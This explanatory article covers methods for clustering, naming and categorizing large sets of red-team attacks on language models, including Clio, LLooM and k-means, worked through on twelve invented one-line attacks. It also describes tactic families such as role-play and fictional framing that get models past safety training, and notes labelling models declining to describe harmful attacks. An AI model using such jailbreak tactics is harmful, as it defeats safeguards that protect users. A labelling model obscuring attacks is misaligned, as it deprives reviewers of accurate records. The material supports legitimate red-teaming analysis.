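# Using language models to name, label and summarize clusters of red-team attacks

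## Red-team attack sets and the four labelling jobs

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system behave harmfully in order to find its weaknesses. Red teams test language models mostly by conversing with them. A person or a second model writes messages meant to draw out insults, dangerous instructions, private details or other output the developer does not want, and the developer uses the results to correct the model. Each attempt is called an attack, whether or not it succeeds, and usually spans a whole conversation.

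Red teams now produce far more attacks than people can read. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants generated 271,588 chats over two weeks. At two minutes per chat, one person would need more than four working years to read them all. Developers and researchers therefore group attacks by similarity, and they increasingly use a language model to describe the groups. This labelling model is distinct from the model under attack, though both may come from the same company.

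### The 2022 attack set

Much of the research on sorting attacks builds on one public dataset from Anthropic. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues collected its 38,961 attacks from 324 US crowdworkers between November 2021 and June 2022, recruiting most of the workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, 2022). Workers were told to "make the AI behave badly" in conversations with an AI assistant that usually lasted one to four turns. They saw a few example topics, wrote down beforehand what they planned to try, and kept to one topic per attack. After every turn they chose the more harmful of two replies, and at the end they rated their own success from 0 to 4.

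Ganguli and colleagues did not define "harmful" for the workers because they considered the concept too complex and subjective, and relied instead on the workers' choices between replies. The open brief encouraged variety but left the attacks without categories. The set is also lopsided, with about 50 workers writing roughly 80% of it. Some of them raised their hourly earnings by reusing templates, such as a request for an insulting term, starting with a given letter, for some group, and changing the group and letter each time. A large cluster in data like these may reflect one worker's habit as much as a common weakness of the model.

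Instructions in later exercises range from an open call for any bad behaviour to a single named risk with its own subcategories, according to *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) examined 76 red-teaming papers and found that 23 did not define harm, only five developed their own definition, and 53 reused an existing list of risks. The categories in a red-team report therefore often come from a different project with different aims.

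### Embeddings, clusters and the hand-named map

An embedding is a list of numbers, typically hundreds or thousands, that represents a text so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. A computer can group texts by meaning by measuring the distances between their embeddings. If each embedding had only two numbers, a fake call from a bank might be at (0.9, 0.1), a fake charity appeal at (0.8, 0.2) and a racist joke at (0.1, 0.9). The two scams would be about 0.14 apart, and the fake call and the joke about 1.13 apart. A cluster is a group of attacks whose embeddings lie close together.

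Ganguli and colleagues embedded each transcript by averaging the numbers that one of their own models computed internally for each piece of it. They then used UMAP, a method that reduces long lists of numbers to two, to plot every attack as a point on a flat map. They named areas of the map by hand, reading attacks, drawing ellipses around areas with a common theme and writing a title on each. The titles follow no single principle. "Piracy" names a topic, "soliciting advice on violence & organized crime" describes what the attacker wanted, and "offensive terms starting with given letter" describes the form of the request. The team also found groups on the map that it had not expected, including a small one on animal abuse and another of subtle attempts to obtain misinformation.

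Such maps need careful reading because UMAP does not preserve the large distances between groups, and points that form a clump on the page may not form one in the original numbers. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) documents published research that misreads maps in this way. The clustering method also matters. In *Risk and Response in Large Language Models*, Harandizadeh, Salinas and Morstatter (2024) automatically grouped the same 38,961 attacks, using a different embedding and a method that leaves out scattered points. This produced 38 clusters and left out 11,365 attacks, 29% of the total. Their cluster of requests for personal information held 1,713 attacks, while Ganguli and colleagues had counted 916 in theirs. Another cluster, of 2,463 attacks, had keywords such as "robot" and "assistant sorry" and matched none of the 2022 tags, so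 Harandizadeh and colleagues assigned it by hand to "Treat Chatbot as a Human".

In all this work, people still chose the titles or matched clusters to categories. Clio, a system for studying everyday use of Claude, summarizes, embeds and clusters conversations, then has a model title the clusters (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024).

### Taxonomies and codebooks

Clusters come from the data, while a harm taxonomy usually exists beforehand. A harm taxonomy is an organized set of harm categories, often with definitions and several levels. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) defines each category in its taxonomy and aims to keep the categories mutually exclusive, so that each hazard belongs to only one.

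A codebook contains the written definitions and rules that human coders follow when they assign categories to texts. Tamme, Hantel and Schepers (2026), in *Who Writes the Codebook?*, require a label, a definition, rules for inclusion and exclusion, and an example for every code, plus one residual code for relevant material that fits nowhere else. An entry for fraud might cover requests for help in getting money or property through false statements and include impersonating a bank or charity. To settle hard cases, it might exclude pressure that involves no false statement.

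### Twelve invented attacks

None of the following attacks is real. Each line stands for a whole conversation.

| No. | Attack in one line |
|---|---|
| 1 | Asks for a letter that presses an elderly aunt to change her will in the writer's favour |
| 2 | Asks for a phone script in which the caller poses as a bank to obtain a customer's passcode |
| 3 | Asks for an earthquake appeal from a charity that does not exist |
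| 4 | Asks for the home address of a former partner, whom the attacker names |
| 5 | Asks how to read a spouse's messages in secret |
| 6 | Asks for an insulting term for an ethnic group that starts with a given letter |
| 7 | Asks for a joke about the stupidity of immigrants |
| 8 | Asks for a false news report that a vaccine causes infertility |
| 9 | Asks how to make a nerve agent at home |
| 10 | Asks the assistant to play a chemist in a novel who explains how to make methamphetamine |
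| 11 | Asks how to hide an eating disorder from parents |
| 12 | Tells the assistant that it is a person and urges it to admit that it hates its makers |

A clustering method would plausibly put attacks 1, 2 and 3 together, since all three are meant to elicit a persuasive text that gets money or property out of somebody. It might also pair 4 with 5, 6 with 7 and 9 with 10. Attacks 8, 11 and 12 have no close neighbour. The method that Harandizadeh and colleagues used can leave such attacks out, whereas k-means, which divides points into a chosen number of groups by repeatedly assigning each to its nearest group centre, puts every attack in a group.

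### Four jobs and their errors

"Labelling the clusters" covers at least four tasks, though papers and tools often treat it as one. The letter to the aunt shows how the tasks differ, because it fits fraud, manipulation and elder abuse at once.

Naming a cluster means giving it a short title. A good title fits most of the members and separates them from neighbouring clusters. "Harmful requests" is too broad, since it would fit every attack in the table. "Scams against the elderly" is too narrow, since only attack 1 mentions an old person. "Getting money by deception or pressure" is about right for attacks 1 to 3. It leaves out the aunt's age, which is fine in a title for three attacks, but anyone scanning several hundred titles for elder abuse will miss this cluster.

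A summary has room to mention the aunt, but it can also invent details or omit them. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested for both errors in *Move Fast and Mend Things*. They had a model summarize Reddit posts about harms from AI, and two researchers checked 100 of the summaries. The harm in the summary was present in the post 93% of the time, and the post's main harm appeared in the summary 96% of the time. The posts were complaints by ordinary users, not attacks, and each summary covered a single post. A summary of a cluster can also misrepresent proportions. "Users seek to exploit elderly relatives" is true of one attack in three here, but a reader would take it as true of them all.

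Choosing a harm label is a different kind of work, because the answer must come from a fixed list. An error here is a label that the list's own definitions rule out, or the absence of one that they require. The will letter therefore has different correct answers under different lists:

- *BELLS-O* (2026), a benchmark for systems that supervise language models, has 11 harm categories. One of them, "Harmful Manipulation", takes in both fraud and psychological manipulation, so the letter goes there without difficulty, and its connection with old age disappears.
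- Tedeschi, Friedrich and colleagues (2024), in *ALERT*, sorted the opening requests of the 2022 attacks into 32 categories. Fraud belongs to "crime-other", together with arson and plagiarism, and no category deals with pressure inside a family. When a request matched the keywords of several categories, a classifier kept only the most probable one.
- The tags that Ganguli and colleagues gave to their reviewers included child abuse and animal abuse but nothing for the abuse of old people.

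Under the fraud entry sketched above, the letter would count as fraud only if it contained a lie. If a codebook has no rule for overlaps, one coder can choose fraud and another manipulation without either making a mistake. When converting one dataset's categories into another's, *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) records both categories and flags the split if two fit, and marks whatever fits none as outside the framework. This sensible rule would also suit single attacks.

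Agreement is harder to score when an item can have several labels. Standard agreement statistics assume one label per item and, as *Human-LLM Collaborative Inductive Coding for Conceptualizing K-12 Educator AI Use* (2026) notes, treat partial overlap as complete disagreement. Tamme and colleagues instead use the MASI distance, which takes partial overlap into account. It equals 1 − (share × weight), where the share is the fraction of the labels chosen by either coder that both chose, and the weight is 1 for identical sets, 2/3 when one set contains the other, 1/3 for partial overlap and 0 for no overlap. Suppose one coder marks the letter as fraud and manipulation, and another marks it as manipulation and elder abuse. They share one label of three, so the distance is 1 − (1/3 × 1/3), or about 0.89. If the second coder had chosen only manipulation, it would be 1 − (1/2 × 2/3), or about 0.67.

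The fourth job is to propose a new category when none on the list fits an attack. A model that reads attack 1 might suggest "exploitation of older or dependent people" and draft a definition. This proposal could fail because it duplicates an existing category, because its definition doesn't settle which attacks belong, or because a single attack is too little to justify it. A model can also fail by proposing nothing, which is harder to notice, and attack 1 then stays under fraud. This job has no answer key because the value of a category depends on what the red team wants to find. Consistency isn't enough to judge the categories either. Tamme and colleagues point out that a model can apply its categories very consistently while those categories hide a distinction that another model would have kept.

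One model may do all of this in sequence. Rowe and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite to code the posts, summarize them, draw topics from the summaries, merge the topics into a taxonomy and assign the posts to it. Because the topics came from the summaries, a detail left out of them could not become a category. They measured the accuracy of the coding and the summaries separately, which is necessary to find where such a loss occurs.

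### Open questions about model labels

A red team that gives these jobs to a model first needs to know how the model produces its names and categories, and what the process leaves out. For example, a privacy rule that discards small groups would remove attack 12 if it were in a group by itself. Five other questions matter too. How often does the model choose the same labels as people who read the attacks? Does a reviewer who finds "fraud" already filled in beside attack 1 still consider elder abuse? How often does the model decline to describe an attack such as attack 9, or call it a "chemistry question", and how does that affect the record? Would attacks 1 to 3 still form one category after a second run, or with a different model? Does a model from a company with its own list of prohibited uses apply that list even when its instructions supply another?

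Few experiments study these questions using red-team attacks. Most use related material, such as toxic comments or ordinary chatbot conversations, so applying their results to attacks is an inference.

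## How a language model names a cluster of attacks

Clio is the best-documented system for naming clusters with a language model. Tamkin and colleagues published its prompts and most of its settings in December 2024. Anthropic built it for everyday conversations with Claude rather than for attacks, but it needs only a set of conversations as input. A small, cheap model summarizes the conversations, and a stronger one names the clusters.

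### One short answer per conversation

Every Clio run starts with a question that picks out one attribute of a conversation, called a facet. For most of their published results, Tamkin and colleagues used either "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" or "What task is the model being asked to perform in this conversation?" Claude 3 Haiku, Anthropic's smallest Claude 3 model, reads the whole conversation and answers in at most two sentences. The prompt includes instructions to answer in English, leave out names, places and other proper nouns, and be specific even when the content is harmful. Clio also supplies the opening words, such as "The user's overall request for the assistant is to", so that all the answers have the same form.

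For attack 2 in the table of twelve, the answer might continue "write a phone script in which the caller poses as a bank to obtain a customer's passcode". For attack 4, it would leave out the former partner's name but keep the request for a home address.

A single Clio run can extract several facets of each conversation. A simple program counts the turns, while the model identifies the language or rates from 1 to 5 how concerning the conversation is. Clio doesn't need to cluster these values, and analysts can use them to colour the finished map, for example to find clusters where Spanish is unusually common. A red team could do the same with the success rating that each worker gave in the 2022 attack set, to find clusters where attacks tended to work.

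### Grouping the answers

Clio embeds the answers and never the conversations themselves. It uses a public embedding model, all-mpnet-base-v2, which represents each answer as 768 numbers, and then runs k-means on the results. K-means looks for k centres that make the total squared distance between the points and their own centres as small as possible. In symbols, it tries to minimize

J = Σⱼ Σ (x in cluster j) ‖x − mⱼ‖²

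where x is the embedding of one answer, mⱼ is the centre of cluster j, and ‖x − mⱼ‖ is the distance between them. After each round of assignments, the algorithm shifts every centre to the average of the points that joined it, and it stops when no point changes group.

Suppose again that an embedding has only two numbers. The table below gives invented positions for the twelve attacks and shows the first assignment step with k = 4, using attacks 2, 5, 7 and 9 as the starting centres. The middle columns show squared distances.

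| Attack | Position | To 2 | To 5 | To 7 | To 9 | Joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Aunt's will | (0.7, 0.1) | 0.04 | 0.26 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 2 |
| 2 Fake bank call | (0.9, 0.1) | 0 | 0.34 | 1.28 | 0.65 | 2 |
| 3 Fake charity | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 2 |
| 4 Home address | (0.6, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 5 |
| 5 Spouse's messages | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.34 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 5 |
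| 6 Ethnic insult | (0.2, 0.9) | 1.13 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 7 |
| 7 Immigrant joke | (0.1, 0.9) | 1.28 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.49 | 7 |
| 8 Vaccine report | (0.5, 0.3) | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.17 | 5 |
| 9 Nerve agent | (0.1, 0.2) | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 Chemist in novel | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.02 | 9 |
| 11 Eating disorder | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 9 |
| 12 Hates its makers | (0.4, 0.8) | 0.74 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 5 |

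Attack 12 narrowly joins the two requests for private information (0.08 against 0.10). The centre that began at attack 5 then moves to (0.525, 0.55), the average of attacks 4, 5, 8 and 12, and the one that began at attack 7 moves to (0.15, 0.9). Attack 12 is now slightly closer to the insults (0.073 against 0.078), so it changes group in the next round. After that, no attack changes group. J has fallen from 0.36 to 0.20, and the final groups are attacks 1–3; 4, 5 and 8; 6, 7 and 12; and 9–11.

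K-means puts every point in a cluster, so the question about hiding an eating disorder ends up with attacks about nerve agents and methamphetamine. In a set of many thousands, with a larger k, it would probably be grouped with more similar attacks. Tamkin and colleagues tried other clustering methods and were surprised by how well k-means worked. They think conversations form a continuous spread rather than separate clumps, and k-means divides that spread into neighbourhoods. Conversations on either side of the border between two clusters may therefore be nearly alike.

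Anthropic doesn't publish the value of k, because a malicious user could use it to work out how much coordinated activity would escape notice. Its cost estimate assumes 1,000 clusters for 100,000 conversations. At that ratio, the 38,961 attacks from 2022 would form about 390 clusters, roughly ten times as many as Harandizadeh and colleagues found in them.

Other teams choose k differently. *Combating Adversarial Attacks with Multi-Agent Debate* (2024) uses k-means to sort prompts from the same Anthropic data into only four clusters. J shrinks as k grows and reaches zero when every attack has its own cluster, so the researchers computed it for one to ten clusters and chose the point where adding more reduced it only marginally. They named the four clusters by reading them. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026), which covers requests for help with cyberattacks, sets k to 14 to match an existing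 list of 14 categories. Keylogging and password cracking each fell mostly into one cluster, while malware and social engineering spread over several. The paper treats this as support for the list, but the support is limited because the researchers took the number of clusters from the list.

### Naming a cluster against its neighbours

The naming model receives a random sample of 50 answers from the cluster and a contrast set, which contains the 50 answers from other clusters that lie closest to the cluster's centre. Tamkin and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model than the one that wrote the answers, at temperature 1, which leaves noticeable randomness in the output. The model first writes a two-sentence description in the past tense and then a name of at most ten words. The name must fit most of the answers in the cluster and distinguish them from the contrast set. For the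 request question, it must also be phrased as a command. The prompt includes "Generate blog spam for gambling websites" as a good example and rules out general names such as "Help with homework".

The small example shows how the contrast set changes a name. The final centre of the cluster with attacks 1, 2 and 3 is at about (0.8, 0.13), and the nearest attack outside the cluster is number 8, the false vaccine report. A model that read only the three members could reasonably call them "Write manipulative or misleading messages". That name is accurate, but it also fits attack 8. Including attack 8 in the contrast set should lead the model to look for what the three members share and attack 8 lacks, which is the aim of getting money. A better name is then "Write messages to get money by deception or pressure".

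The contrast set matters more as clusters become finer. A large red-team set might contain one cluster of fake bank calls, another of false charity appeals and a third of investment fraud. Without a contrast set, all three could be named "Write scam messages". With one, the first might be named "Write phone scripts impersonating banks to obtain passcodes". Tamkin and colleagues do not report an experiment that isolates the effect of the contrast set, so the case for it rests on reasoning like this.

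Contrast also has drawbacks. Each name depends on the neighbouring clusters, so new attacks can change a cluster's name even when its own members stay the same. The model may also omit traits that neighbouring clusters share. For example, if the fake bank calls and the investment frauds both target old people, both names may leave out age.

Sampling can also leave unusual attacks out of a cluster's name and description. If two of a cluster's 100 attacks describe something unusual, a random sample of 50 will miss both about a quarter of the time.

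### How the question shapes the clusters

Clio embeds the answers, so the question determines which conversations lie close together. Tamkin and colleagues illustrate this by contrasting a question about a conversation's topic with one about the user's prompting style. The table below gives invented answers for four of the twelve attacks.

| Attack | Overall request | Task for the model | Prompting style |
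|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Spread a false claim about a vaccine | Write a news report | Plain instruction |
| 9 | Learn to make a nerve agent | Explain a chemical process | Plain question |
| 10 | Learn to make methamphetamine | Play a character in a novel | Gives the assistant a fictional role |
| 12 | Make the assistant express hatred of its makers | Speak about its own feelings | Tells the assistant that it is a person |

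Under the first question, attack 10 belongs with attack 9 because both ask for dangerous chemistry. Under the third, attack 10 belongs with attack 12 because both attackers try to give the assistant a different identity, and attack 8 belongs with attack 9 because both are blunt. Under the task question, attack 8 would probably go with the other requests for a piece of writing, including the letter to the aunt. None of these groupings is wrong. A team needs the first to learn which harms its model produces, and the third to learn which tricks get past the model's training.

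Even a single cluster name can combine the form of a request with its subject. The Clio paper includes a conversation from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, with a quiz question about the American colonists' complaints against England. Clio put it in a cluster named "Answer or create multiple-choice questions on historical and political topics". The hand-drawn map of 2022 also had some titles based on form and others based on subject.

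Work on red-team data shows the same dependence. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) describes an automatic attacker that combines a harmful query with a tactic for getting the target model to comply. After a campaign against Llama-3-70B, the researchers clustered the successful attacks twice. Clustering the query embeddings gave 14 topics, and clustering the tactic embeddings gave nine families of tactics, including role-play, fictional framing and obfuscation. A report that contained only the topic clusters would not show how the attacks succeeded.

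A language model can also group attacks without embeddings. In *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting (PCAP)* (2026), it reads each attack and assigns it to a strategy, using descriptions that the researchers wrote beforehand. The instructions treat "As someone who..." as context only, and count an attack as role-play only if it explicitly tells the target model to act as a character. This approach is clear and easy to check, but it is less likely to reveal a strategy that the researchers did not foresee.

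Clio can also sort conversations into a fixed list. For *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), Anthropic used it to assign conversations directly to the occupational tasks in O*NET, a US government database of jobs. Anthropic then repeated the analysis by clustering the conversations first and matching each cluster to a task. The two methods gave similar results for many questions, such as how much use falls into each occupational group. This agreement concerns totals, and because both methods used the same list of tasks, it doesn't show that clustering would have produced that list.

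### What a run costs

Tamkin and colleagues estimate that one run over 100,000 conversations costs $48.81. Reading the conversations and writing the answers costs $45.00, naming the clusters costs $3.75, and arranging them into levels costs $0.06. This assumes that each conversation has 1,000 tokens (the word fragments providers charge for) and each answer has 100 tokens. At that rate, the 38,961 attacks of 2022 would cost about $19 to process.

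The cost estimate for naming looks too low because it allows about 1,000 tokens of input per cluster, while 100 answers of 100 tokens each total 10,000. With the right count, naming would cost about $31 and the whole run about $76, which is still small compared with the cost of human readers. Conversation length affects the cost more. If each attack were a 20,000-token record of an AI agent at work, the input alone would have cost over $500 with Claude 3 Haiku. Models and prices have changed since 2024, so these figures are now only a rough guide. The prompts also work with later models. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) ran the summarizing prompt on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

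Developers outside Anthropic have rebuilt the method. *Kura* is an open-source library that summarizes conversations, clusters them with a faster variant of k-means and names the clusters. Its documentation advises against using it on fewer than 100 conversations, because reading them by hand may be quicker. In *Local LLM Version of Anthropic's Hierarchical Conversation Clusterer*, Phylliida (2025) announced a version for models that run on the user's own computers and applied it to about 400,000 conversations with Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. Local models are useful to red teams, whose data may be too dangerous or confidential to send to another company.

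Two research systems vary this method. *HERCULES* (2025) applies k-means repeatedly, first to the data and then to the resulting clusters, and has a language model describe the clusters. *Urania* (2025) follows Clio's general approach but adds differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one conversation can affect the output. It groups about 4,000 short summaries into roughly 70 clusters, and Google's Gemini proposes a name for each cluster from its summaries. Gemini then compares the names alone and removes overlaps, whereas Clio uses its contrast set to make names distinct at an earlier stage.

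### Concept induction

A cluster name has to cover a whole group, and groups are often untidy. Lam, Teoh and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Induction*, drop that requirement. Their system, LLooM, takes a set of texts and proposes concepts, each with a short name and a yes-or-no question that tests whether a text belongs. It works in a loop:

1. A language model picks out quotations from each text and condenses them into two to four bullet points of five to eight words.
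2. The system separates the bullet points from their texts, embeds them and clusters them with HDBSCAN, a method that can leave points out.
3. A stronger model reads each cluster of bullet points and proposes patterns that link some of them. For each pattern it writes a name of two to four words, a test question and one or two of the best examples.
4. A model applies every test question to every text and answers on a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree".
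5. Texts that match no concept, or only very general ones, go through the process again.

The second step matters most for the letter to the aunt. Clio gives that attack one embedding and one cluster. LLooM might reduce it to two points, "pressure relative over inheritance" and "target is an elderly aunt". If these fall into different clusters, the attack could match both "Financial manipulation" and "Exploiting older people". The second concept would come with a question such as "Does the text try to take advantage of an older person?", which a reviewer can read, dispute and rewrite. An analyst can also steer the model with a seed term, such as "victims", much as Clio's opening question does.

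Lam and colleagues tried LLooM on a sample of about 200 from 496 social media posts about feminism in a dataset of toxic content. They compared it with BERTopic, a standard tool that clusters embeddings and describes each cluster by its keywords. BERTopic left 44.4% of the posts without a topic, while LLooM left 9.5%. LLooM also found concepts of attitude and tone, such as "Devaluation of men" and "Expressing frustration", where BERTopic gave strings like "feminists, feminism, feminist". But coverage can make a method look better than it is, since a broad concept can cover many posts without describing them in much detail. LLooM matched only half of BERTopic's topics and had no concept for patriarchy or unequal pay, both of which BERTopic found.

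A harder test used summaries of bills in the US Congress that people had already sorted by topic. LLooM's concepts recovered 74% of the human topics on average, compared with 56% for GPT-4 Turbo with a direct prompt and 29% for BERTopic. GPT-3.5 matched the concepts to the topics, and its coverage scores differed from a manual check by seven percentage points on average. Bills are orderly documents with conventional subjects, so the result is weak evidence of how well these methods would work on attacks that disguise their purpose.

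The method is also expensive per text. A run cost $1.44 on average, about 80% of it for step 4. With samples of at most 200 texts, this is at least 0.7 cents per text, compared with about 0.05 cents per conversation for Clio, though the two used different models. Applying twenty concepts to the whole 2022 attack set would require almost 780,000 judgements. Developing the concepts on a sample and applying only the useful ones to the rest would be cheaper.

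### Pipelines for attacks and harmful output

Language models were naming clusters of attacks before Clio existed. In *Unveiling Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models* (2023), Kour, Zalmanovici and colleagues at IBM combined attacks from the Anthropic set with model-written attacks and looked for regions where a target model answered harmfully. Clustering by meaning alone can hide such a region inside a larger group of attacks that mostly failed. Their best method therefore starts with every attack in its own cluster and merges the closest pairs, but only if the replies in the merged cluster would still be similarly harmful. They compared the five most vulnerable clusters for each target model with seven harm labels. The scores ranged from 0.16 to 0.33, where 0 is a chance match and 1 is a perfect one. They had partly expected weak agreement, because they think a model's weak spots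 often cut across predefined categories.

Kour and colleagues choose the examples for naming a cluster differently from Clio. They start with the most central attack in the cluster and repeatedly add the one farthest from those already chosen. They then give these examples, without a contrast set, to a small language model to write a title. Examples chosen this way show the range of the cluster and are likely to include the two unusual members that a random sample of 50 may miss. However, this method gives outliers more weight than their numbers justify, which can make the title vaguer in order to cover them. A mixture of random and deliberately diverse examples may be better for a red team looking for rare harms, but neither Kour and colleagues nor Tamkin and colleagues test one.

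The largest recent example, *HarmProfile* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026), studies more than 80,000 harmful texts written by 23 models, rather than the prompts attackers sent. The team fixed a taxonomy of 15 categories and 57 subcategories in advance, drawing on safety standards and the usage policies of AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. For 15 high-risk subcategories, BERTopic then found fine-grained topics, which GPT-5.5 merged into 131 named clusters. Financial scams, for instance, divide into eight clusters, including "Romance, Family, and Emergency-Trust Scam Lures" and "Investment, Crypto, and Trading-Fraud Schemes".

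At this level the names are informative, and a developer could act on many of them. Others seem to describe clusters of leftover texts. "Contextual Harassment in Gaming, Health, and Ambiguous Attack Frames" covers 103 texts that seem to have little in common except that they fit nowhere else, and "Multilingual or Ambiguous Self-Harm Risk Signals" mixes the language of a text with how clear its meaning is. A long list joined by "and" is a useful warning that the model has named a cluster of leftovers.

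Because the categories came first, a theme that runs across several of them, such as the exploitation of old people through scams, harassment and bad medical advice, could appear only in pieces, split among separate categories. Ma and colleagues also steered the models away from repeating themselves to get varied material, so a cluster of 400 texts is not evidence that its theme is twice as common in practice as the theme of a cluster of 200.

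## How named clusters are grouped into a tree of harm categories

The 2022 attack set would produce about 390 cluster names, too many to take in at a glance, and larger sets produce thousands. Clio therefore groups the named clusters into broader ones, and groups those again, until a short list remains. The result is a tree whose lowest level consists of the k-means clusters, called base clusters. Each higher cluster is the parent of the clusters it contains. Charts in red-team reports usually show the top of the tree, so the method of building it largely determines which harms appear separately.

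### Building a level

Tamkin and colleagues build the tree from the bottom up, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that also names the base clusters. Each pass has six steps:

1. Clio embeds the name and description of every cluster.
2. K-means sorts the clusters into neighbourhoods of 40 on average. This step is needed only because all the names and descriptions together may be too long for the model to read at once.
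3. For each neighbourhood, the model reads the clusters inside it and the nearest ones outside it, and proposes broader categories. The outside clusters help it to handle themes that straddle a border.
4. The model reads the proposals from all neighbourhoods and merges near-duplicates into one list.
5. The model takes each cluster in turn and chooses a parent from the list. Clio shuffles the list so that its order doesn't bias the choice.
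6. The model writes a new name and description for each parent, based on the clusters it received.

The parents then go through the same steps, and so on up to the top. The number of categories at each level follows a rule:

n_l / n_(l−1) = (n_top / n_base)^(1/(L−1))

Here n_l is the number of clusters at level l, n_base the number of base clusters, n_top the number of top categories, and L the number of levels, including the base. The right-hand side doesn't depend on l, so every level is smaller than the one below it by the same factor.

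With 1,000 base clusters, ten top categories and three levels, the ratio is (10/1,000)^(1/2) = 0.1, so the middle level has 100 categories. The first pass uses 1,000/40 = 25 neighbourhoods, and if they contribute equally, the model proposes about four categories in each. The second pass has two or three neighbourhoods, since it starts from only 100 clusters. With four levels, the ratio would be about 0.215, and the levels would have 1,000, 215, 46 and 10 clusters. For the 390 clusters of the 2022 set, a three-level tree would have 62 categories in the middle.

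These numbers are targets. The prompts let the model return between 50% and 150% as many names, so the middle level in the first example could have 50 to 150. *Values in the Wild* (2025), an Anthropic study that used Clio's framework to sort 3,307 values expressed by Claude in conversations, produced levels of 266, 26 and 5 clusters. The rule gives a target of about 36 for the middle level, so 26 is within the allowed range.

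Tamkin and colleagues budget six cents for arranging 1,000 base clusters, assuming only 600 tokens of output. That must be too low if the model answers separately for each cluster, as the prompt for step 5 implies, because the two passes place 1,100 clusters and every answer must include the full name of the chosen parent. At about 2,000 tokens of input and 100 of output per placement, step 5 alone would cost about $8, which is still cheap enough to allow extra checks.

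### Every cluster gets a parent

The prompt for step 5 includes the instruction "You MUST assign the specific cluster to the best higher-level cluster" and a warning against superficial matches, such as putting online harassment under technology because both involve online platforms. But it has no option for clusters that fit none of the categories. It lists only the names of the possible parents, without descriptions, so the model has to infer where a category such as "fraud" ends.

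Suppose a large attack set contains 60 attacks like the letter to the aunt, enough to form their own base cluster. The table shows this cluster and the ones above it in an invented tree.

| Stage | Name | What a reader can still tell |
|---|---|---|
| Base cluster | Write letters pressing elderly relatives to change their wills | Age, family, pressure, inheritance |
| Proposed parent | Manipulate relatives and partners for money | Family, pressure, money |
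| Parent after merging of near-duplicates | Deceive partners and relatives to obtain money | Family, money |
| Parent after renaming | Write romance and family-emergency scam messages | Family, money |
| Top category | Commit fraud and financial crime | Money |

No step contains an obvious mistake. In step 4 the model merges the proposal with a similar one about romance scams. In step 5 it has to choose a parent, and the merged category is the closest. Eleven of the parent's twelve clusters are scams, so in step 6 the model names it after them. The letter to the aunt may contain no lies, yet it now counts as fraud in the chart. An analyst can still find the original name at the bottom of the tree by searching for "elderly" or opening the right branch, but nothing in the chart would prompt them to look.

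The model could have proposed "Exploit older or dependent people" in step 3, but only if it had been shown several such clusters together. Other attacks on the same theme might ask how to sedate a difficult parent, take over a grandparent's bank account or cut an older relative off from friends. Their names would probably place them in the neighbourhoods for drugs, account theft and abusive relationships. Only one of the 40 clusters in each neighbourhood would then be about an older person, so the model would have little reason to build a category around it. Step 4 can't fix this because the model reads only the proposed names in that step. A harm that cuts across familiar categories is therefore unlikely to become a category, and its clusters must be placed in other categories.

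Tamkin and colleagues tested this stage by reviewing 1,094 placements by hand. They found that 97% of the parents' titles matched their contents, with 95% for ordinary conversations and 99% for those that Anthropic's safety tools had flagged. In a second test, they generated conversations on known topics, fixed the top categories to those topics and let Clio place the base clusters. It recovered the right category for 94% of ordinary conversations and 84% of harmful ones. They attribute the gap partly to overlapping categories, such as fringe conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health practices, and partly to the model's evasiveness about harmful material.

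Neither test covers the case of the aunt. In the first test, a reviewer would probably accept "Commit fraud and financial crime" as an accurate title for a hundred clusters that include hers. In the second, every conversation was written for one of the categories on the list, so each had a proper place. A more similar error occurred when Clio had to invent the top categories itself and put a significant fraction of the questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues".

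Other tools have adopted the rule. The prompts of *Evalet* (2025), a tool for evaluating model outputs, include it in almost the same words.

One alternative is to leave out whatever fits poorly. *Security and Privacy Taxonomy Generation from Mobile App Reviews* (2026) matches short labels to the most similar category and keeps only matches that score at least 0.5, where 1 means the same direction in the embedding space. A threshold like this could catch attack 12, which urges the assistant to admit that it hates its makers, because that resembles no ordinary harm. It would probably miss the letter to the aunt, which is very similar to fraud. For such cases it would make more sense to ask the model, after each placement, whether the parent's name omits anything important about the cluster. This is affordable at a few dollars per run, but none of these systems appears to do it.

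### A list of fixed length

The top of the tree has about ten categories because someone chose that number. With 1,000 base clusters, each top category contains 100 of them on average. A harm with only three clusters could have its own category, but that category would take up a tenth of the list while covering 0.3% of the clusters. The prompt for merging proposals tells the model to choose names that together represent the diversity of the original list, with a slight preference for names that clearly describe harm. Both instructions help a rare harm a little, but the limit on the length of the list makes it harder for that harm to get its own category.

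The five top categories in *Values in the Wild* are Personal, Protective, Practical, Social and Epistemic values, none of which suggests that anything is wrong. The useful finding was at the bottom of the tree, where the 3,307 individual values included "sexual exploitation", "dominance" and "amorality", each found in fewer than 0.16% of the conversations studied. The researchers traced these values to particular tasks and passed possible jailbreaks, meaning attempts to get around a model's safety training, to Anthropic's safety teams.

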